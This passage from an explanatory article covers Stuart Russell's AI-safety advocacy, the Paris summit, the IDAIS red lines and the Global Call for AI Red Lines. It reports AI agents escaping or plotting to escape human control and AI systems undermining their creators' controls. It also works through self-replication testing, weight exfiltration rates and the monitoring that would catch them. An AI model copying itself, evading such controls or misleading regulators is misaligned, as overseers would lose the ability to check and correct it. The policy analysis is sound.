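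The economist Joseph Stiglitz thought the main problems were social and political, because companies' interests differ from society's and regulation can only partly correct this. Russell's mathematical guarantees would not by themselves solve these problems, since a system could provably do what its owner wants and still leave one company dominating the economy. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, said online platforms reward lying, and she told the AI researchers in the audience that they were partly responsible.

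Benjamin Hilton of Britain's AI Safety Institute presented safety cases, a more modest way of placing the burden on developers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways already write them. A developer might argue that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, support this with test results, and add that its monitoring would catch the attempts its tests had missed. An assessor can challenge each step. A safety case does not need a mathematical proof, so developers can write one for an LLM today, but a single weak piece of evidence limits how far the whole case can be trusted.

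Russell closed the conference with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. *IASEAI '25* (2025), by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, adds industry leaders to the intended audience. Russell called for international cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research. These demands fell mostly on governments, since companies cannot bind their competitors to a standard and researchers cannot allocate public money. The Center for AI Policy also noted that the conference had mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety, and said the debate needed people who doubted that regulation was wise.

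### The AI Action Summit

Some of those doubters were in Paris three days later, when France and India chaired the third government summit on 10 and 11 February. Russell was among the experts who attended. USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) noted that the organisers had dropped "safety" from the summit's name. Bletchley and Seoul had been small meetings focused tightly on safety, whereas RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* called Paris "a successful fundraiser". At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France.

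The summit's closing statement dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI. The official text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists aims that include narrowing digital divides and speeding up progress towards the UN's development goals. Knott counted 58 countries that signed it. He found nothing concrete in it about AI risks and no mention of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley for the summit. Tegmark said the statement ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley on smarter-than-human AI.

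China signed, but the United States and Britain did not, as MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) reported. The British government objected that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security. Part of this complaint was close to Tegmark's, while the American objection was nearly the opposite.

JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity. He wanted "pro-growth AI policies" and warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Danaylov (2025) adds in *IASEAI’25 vs. The AI Action Summit* that Vance wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and expected it to help workers. Vance also suggested that large companies may ask for safety rules because these protect them from competitors.

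This last argument has some force against Russell's own proposals. A licence and a safety proof cost about the same whether a company has ten million customers or none, so they burden newcomers most. A regulator writing rules in 2025 would also have had to guess at uses not yet invented. If the rules prevented a new medical treatment, the patients it would have helped would never find out, whereas people notice the harm done by an existing product much more easily.

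### Does safety slow innovation?

Russell gave his fullest answer to the view that regulation stifles innovation in the January 2026 webinar. His main example was the Boeing 737 Max, and he said that "in this case it was the other way around." By his account, Boeing avoided proper certification to get the aircraft to market quickly. Two crashes killed 346 people, the affair cost about $80 billion, and the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation to Airbus.

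American regulators did certify the 737 Max, but they left much of the checking to Boeing, so the example illustrates weak oversight. It also shows that a company can lose more by skipping safety work than by doing it. But Boeing had been building safe airliners for decades, whereas AI developers do not know how to prove an LLM safe, so the same requirement could leave them with no product.

Russell accepted that consequence, as he had in his Senate testimony. He imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers instead of building aeroplanes. The companies tell the regulator that the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. They say they cannot guarantee anything because they do not know how the birds work. Russell suggested that training a huge network nobody understands may be the wrong way to build AI if people need guarantees about what it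 does.

Russell's claim that safety and innovation are compatible is about AI in the long run. In the short run his rules would cost today's developers a great deal, and Vance's audience included people who had just invested billions in those developers' current methods. Russell's argument also depends on somebody finding another method that works.

The rules should be stricter for worse harms. Russell thought a regulator might tolerate a system that impersonated a person once a month. For extinction he suggested a limit of one chance in 100 million per year, ten times stricter than the nuclear figure he had given the senators. Over a century that is about one in a million. He contrasted this with a 20% probability of extinction, which is 200,000 times higher. Nobody can yet measure either probability for a real system.

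Liability might prompt companies to act sooner. In the early days of domestic electricity, faulty equipment caused fires and electrocutions, and insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test products. Russell expected a similar sequence in AI. If companies had to pay for the harm they caused, they would need insurance, and insurers would insist on safety procedures. This could work for frequent, moderate harms such as bad medical advice, but it works poorly for the largest ones because no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

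Russell blamed venture capitalists for the American turn away from safety. He said that safety had been a bipartisan subject before the 2024 election, but that venture capitalists then pushed for deregulation, at first through Donald Trump, and that the Republican party followed. His account leaves out Republicans such as Hawley, who introduced his bill with Blumenthal seven months after Vance's speech.

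### The race between companies and between countries

In January 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with a cheap and capable model, Russell told the *Financial Times* that the race to AGI was a race towards the edge of a cliff. In a newspaper interview that December, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he described a chief executive who feared an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. But Russell said that if company heads tried to slow down, "they'll just get replaced".

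Suppose, for illustration, that five AI companies are racing, and each adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 10%. If one company stops, it loses its business and cuts the chance to 8% at best. If its staff and customers move to the other four, the chance may hardly fall. All five might prefer a rule that stopped everyone, even though none gains by stopping alone. This is why Russell directs his demands at governments even when he thinks a company's leader agrees with him.

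Countries are in a similar position, but no government has authority over them. Tegmark told the IASEAI conference that the United States and China were in a "suicide race". He argued that each should restrict AGI at home out of self-interest and then seek an international agreement. If nobody can control AGI, winning is worth nothing, and a country should stop even if its rival continues. A leader who thinks the winner could control it still has a reason to race. The disagreement over racing is therefore largely about whether anyone can learn to control AGI in time.

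Russell also rejected the argument that regulation would hand victory to China, saying that China has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world". Chinese rules show that a country can regulate AI heavily and still have a strong industry. But many of them concern political content and the labelling of synthetic media, so they are little evidence of whether China would accept limits on AGI.

### The second conference and the response of governments

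Russell was in New Delhi in February 2026, when India hosted the next government summit. He told a session there that harms from AI cross borders and that safety needs coordinated international action, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). IASEAI's second conference opened a few days later at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries took part, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

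On 24 February Russell described the present by asking the audience to imagine, "just hypothetically", that the world was developing AGI, had set up tests for it, and then saw systems fail the tests and behave dangerously. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* reported that his examples included AI agents escaping human control or plotting to do so, and that he thought such "flashing warning signals" should make policymakers act.

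Researchers usually see this behaviour in scenarios they have built to provoke it, so the results do not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. This is a serious gap in the evidence if regulators have to prove danger, but it counts against the developer if, as Russell proposes, developers have to prove safety.

The proceedings, which IASEAI (2026) published in July, contain 58 items and reflect the association's mix of subjects. One paper is about which tasks people want robots to take over, and another is about stopping language models from revealing private information in the wrong setting.

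No government appears to have adopted the ten points or credited IASEAI with a law. The United States sent no meaningful delegation to the second conference, according to a news summary by The Gentle Light. Scientific cooperation has gone better. At a conference in Singapore in spring 2025, researchers agreed on priorities for safety research, and Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent people. IASEAI has been seeking accreditation with the UN and UNESCO, and a formal link with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's standards are voluntary, but a legislature can make one binding by writing it into law.

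## From the scientists' dialogues to the Global Call for AI Red Lines

At the Communications and Digital Committee on 19 September 2023, Baroness Featherstone asked Russell what the British government should do about AI. He asked for disclosure rules and then for red lines, meaning outright prohibitions that apply whatever a system's benefits. For example, he said a system must not replicate itself, break into another computer system, disclose national secrets, or advise terrorists on building biological weapons. Doing any of these would disqualify a system during training or testing and trigger an immediate recall after release.

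Russell did not insist on these four, telling the peers, "You can choose from a menu." As in the Senate, he cared more about making developers understand their own systems. In January 2025, according to China Daily, he told reporters that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to write down easily what "safe" means, and that it is easier to list a few things nobody wants it to do.

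### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

An international rule would need China's agreement. In October 2023 Russell, Bengio and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Russell's Berkeley centre, CHAI, published the meeting's statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement's 19 signatories wanted governments to define red lines and immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers would first have to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross the lines. If they could not, Russell said, "they cannot build or deploy their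 systems."

The Ditchley signatories did not say what the lines should be. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls non-exhaustive:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.
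- No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

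Enforcing the other four rules depends on the rule against deception, because regulators would rely heavily on tests, and a system that can hide its abilities makes those tests worthless. The rules on copying, cyberattacks and deception prohibit the ability itself, so a system could break them without doing any harm.

To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed that governments register large models and training runs, and that access to global markets depend on a country's regulations passing an international audit. The signatories included the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The scientists then presented the list to Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, but no government adopted it there.

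In Venice that September, the scientists worked on how to apply the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case with a quantitative analysis, and a state could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. The scientists also wanted states to plan jointly for AI emergencies and fund research on checking one another's claims.

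Geoffrey Hinton joined Yao and Russell in Shanghai in July 2025 for a dialogue on AI deception. The signatories warned that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. According to IDAIS, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The Global Call followed two months later.

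The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Russell signed its declaration, as he had the previous four statements. The signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought biological misuse would follow soon after, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). If they were right, governments had little time left to enforce the Beijing rule on cyberattacks.

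### What makes a red line workable

Russell and eight colleagues set out three criteria for a red line in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). The prohibited behaviour should be defined clearly enough to measure, violations should cause severe harm that societies plainly regard as unacceptable, and the rule should apply in the same way in every country and context. They added that compliance should be difficult, because a rule that a company could meet by adding a simple filter to its system's output would do little to improve safety engineering.

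They also separated unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. A government that bans mass surveillance restricts what people do with AI, and it usually punishes violators afterwards. A rule on behaviour restricts the system itself, even when the user's request is legitimate. For example, an AI agent must not spy on someone through a webcam to complete an innocent task. Regulators can impose this kind of rule through design requirements before release.

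The article lists nine possible behavioural lines without advocating any of them, and acknowledges that several fail its own criteria. Whether advice on weapons of mass destruction is effective depends on what the user already knows. Countries define defamation and discrimination differently. The line against physical attacks on people has a possible exception for authorised military use, which is hard to reconcile with universality or with the ban on autonomous killing that Russell had sought from the Senate. The article omits national secrets, which were on his list for the Lords. That may be because states want to protect their own secrets and learn other states' secrets.

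*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains how to draft a red line. Policymakers first identify behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then work through the cases in between until the remaining doubt is negligible. For power-seeking, a difficult case, the essay suggests testing whether an action leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. That test seems too broad, since an agent might fail it by installing useful software.

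### Self-replication, from definition to sanction

Self-replication is easier to define because copying is an identifiable event. An engineer who installs a model on a second server has approved the copy, so nobody has broken the rule. A model that secretly sends its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, to a rented computer has clearly broken it. It is less clear whether an agent breaks the rule by starting ten more agents that run the same model on its owner's account, or by writing code that its developer uses to train a successor. The Beijing wording covers new systems of similar ability, so a regulator would have to decide whether a manager who approves that code without reading it has given "explicit human approval and assistance".

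The developer then has to show that its system will comply. Suppose it runs 10,000 trials on a sealed network, gives the model access to its own weights and a reason to copy them, and sees no attempt. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If customers put the model in similar situations a million times a day, it might make as many as 300 attempts daily. This estimate assumes that customers behave like the testers. The OECD essay adds that people deliberately search for jailbreaks, the tricks Russell had described to the Lords, and that random trials may miss them.

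A safety case could therefore include controls outside the model. The developer might store the weights where the model cannot read them and limit how fast data can leave its network. Copying out one terabyte of weights at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, which gives monitors time to notice. These controls are practical now, but they do not work for models that anyone can download. They also let a developer satisfy the rule while learning almost nothing about how its model works, which would defeat much of Russell's purpose. He and his World Economic Forum colleagues would prefer a formal proof, which no developer can yet supply.

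A developer without a convincing case would not get permission to release its system. If the system tried to copy itself in testing, the developer would have to redesign it. After release, monitoring software could shut the system down automatically, and the regulator could then order a recall and impose a fine. Russell wanted the evidence before release because none of these measures would retrieve a copy that had already escaped.

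### The Global Call of September 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines took the idea beyond scientists. Russell's Berkeley centre organised it with two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. Maria Ressa announced it in New York on 22 September 2025, at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, later gave totals of more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

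The Call is an open letter. No UN body voted on it, and it binds no government. Its signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

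Russell told reporters at the launch that companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". He said the industry had to choose a technology with safety built in from the start, and that others had to be able to check this. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* (2025) also reported his answer to critics who say regulation blocks innovation. He called it "nonsense" that people who want AI for medical diagnosis must accept AGI that could destroy the world.

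That answer works for AGI, but many possible red lines would also affect products already on sale, because a chatbot does not have to be AGI to impersonate a person or help someone make a weapon. According to Mashable's *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N. Here’s what they might be* (2025), Russell said in an earlier essay, "Make AI safe or make safe AI?", that no large language model could demonstrate compliance with even a short list of red lines.

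In October, a month after the Call, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that Russell also signed. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The Call would limit what AI does and how people use it, while the statement would stop developers from building systems above a certain level of ability.

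### Which lines, and who would enforce them?

Mashable called the Call "a very nonspecific declaration" and suggested that its vagueness allowed people who disagreed about AI to sign it. Hinton feared that AGI was coming, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted it would arrive soon. In a post titled *AI red lines*, Marcus said he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the Call's warning that AI could surpass human abilities, and that he had a different view of what current models were doing. He signed anyway because he thought the world had done too little about the risks.

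The organisers did not endorse any particular lines and said that scientists and diplomats would have to define them together. A commenter on LessWrong's *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* saw this as an advantage, since negotiators can decide where to set the limits. This is a reasonable way to start a negotiation, but the Call asked governments to finish an agreement in fifteen months without giving them a draft. The Beijing signatories, many of whom also signed the Call, had already agreed on five lines that could have served as one.

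The organisers continued working on definitions. The Athens Roundtable, an annual policy meeting, discussed measurable and enforceable thresholds in private, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The campaign held six workshops in six months and says the same six subjects came up at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Agreement on subjects is useful, but most of the drafting remains because a term such as "loss of control" does not specify what a tester should look for.

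For enforcement, the campaign suggests a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told reporters that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth". The campaign points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Those inspectors could see and weigh what they were checking, whereas an AI inspector would have to establish which model a data centre was running and what it could do, without exposing the owner's secrets. The Venice signatories wanted states to fund research on this problem because reliable methods did not yet exist.

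Mashable also ridiculed the idea that companies would voluntarily withdraw their models until they could prove them safe. Russell wanted governments to compel companies to do this, so American opposition was a more serious obstacle. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to establish centralised control of AI. Transformer had already predicted that American opposition would keep the Call from having much effect on policy.

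The campaign answers that countries agreed to ban landmines in 1997 even though the largest military powers refused to join. The comparison is limited because a country can protect its own people by clearing its minefields, whatever its neighbours do. Banning dangerous AI systems at home does much less for a country with no advanced AI industry, since a system built in California or Beijing could still harm it. A coalition without the United States could still deny companies access to its markets, as the Beijing signatories had suggested, but this would influence the companies only if those markets were large enough.

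### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The General Assembly had created two new UN bodies for AI shortly before the Call. One is a scientific panel, which Transformer compares to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly's president, Baerbock, launched on 25 September 2025. She said in her speech, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025), that the Dialogue was meant to give every country a voice in shaping the technology. The panel can assess evidence and the Dialogue can bring governments together, but neither can prohibit a system or inspect a company.

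The Call's organisers suggested that the panel identify red lines that inspectors could verify, and that the Dialogue publish a list after its July 2026 meeting in Geneva. Under their proposal, a General Assembly resolution or a group of willing governments would then open treaty negotiations by the end of 2026. The campaign reports contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but does not name a government that has endorsed a specific line in response. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, participants at a 2026 meeting in Geneva were still pressing for agreed red lines. No resolution or joint statement opening negotiations appears to have followed by early December.

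The Security Council has also taken up the subject. In *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, welcomed a French initiative at the Council and wrote that the Council had treated loss of control over AI as a matter of international peace and security for the first time. France wanted independent evaluation of models, oversight, and legal liability for companies. These proposals are close to Russell's, but they were France's position, not a decision of the Council.

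The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles the emergency arrangements that scientists proposed in Venice, and could help the two rivals respond to an accident. The Call had asked for rules to prevent such accidents.

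Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In its account, China said that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

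In 2024, before the Call, the leaders of the two countries agreed on their clearest red line, that humans and not AI should control the use of nuclear weapons. The rule satisfies two of Russell's criteria because it is short and almost nobody objects to it. But the countries set up no inspections to verify compliance.
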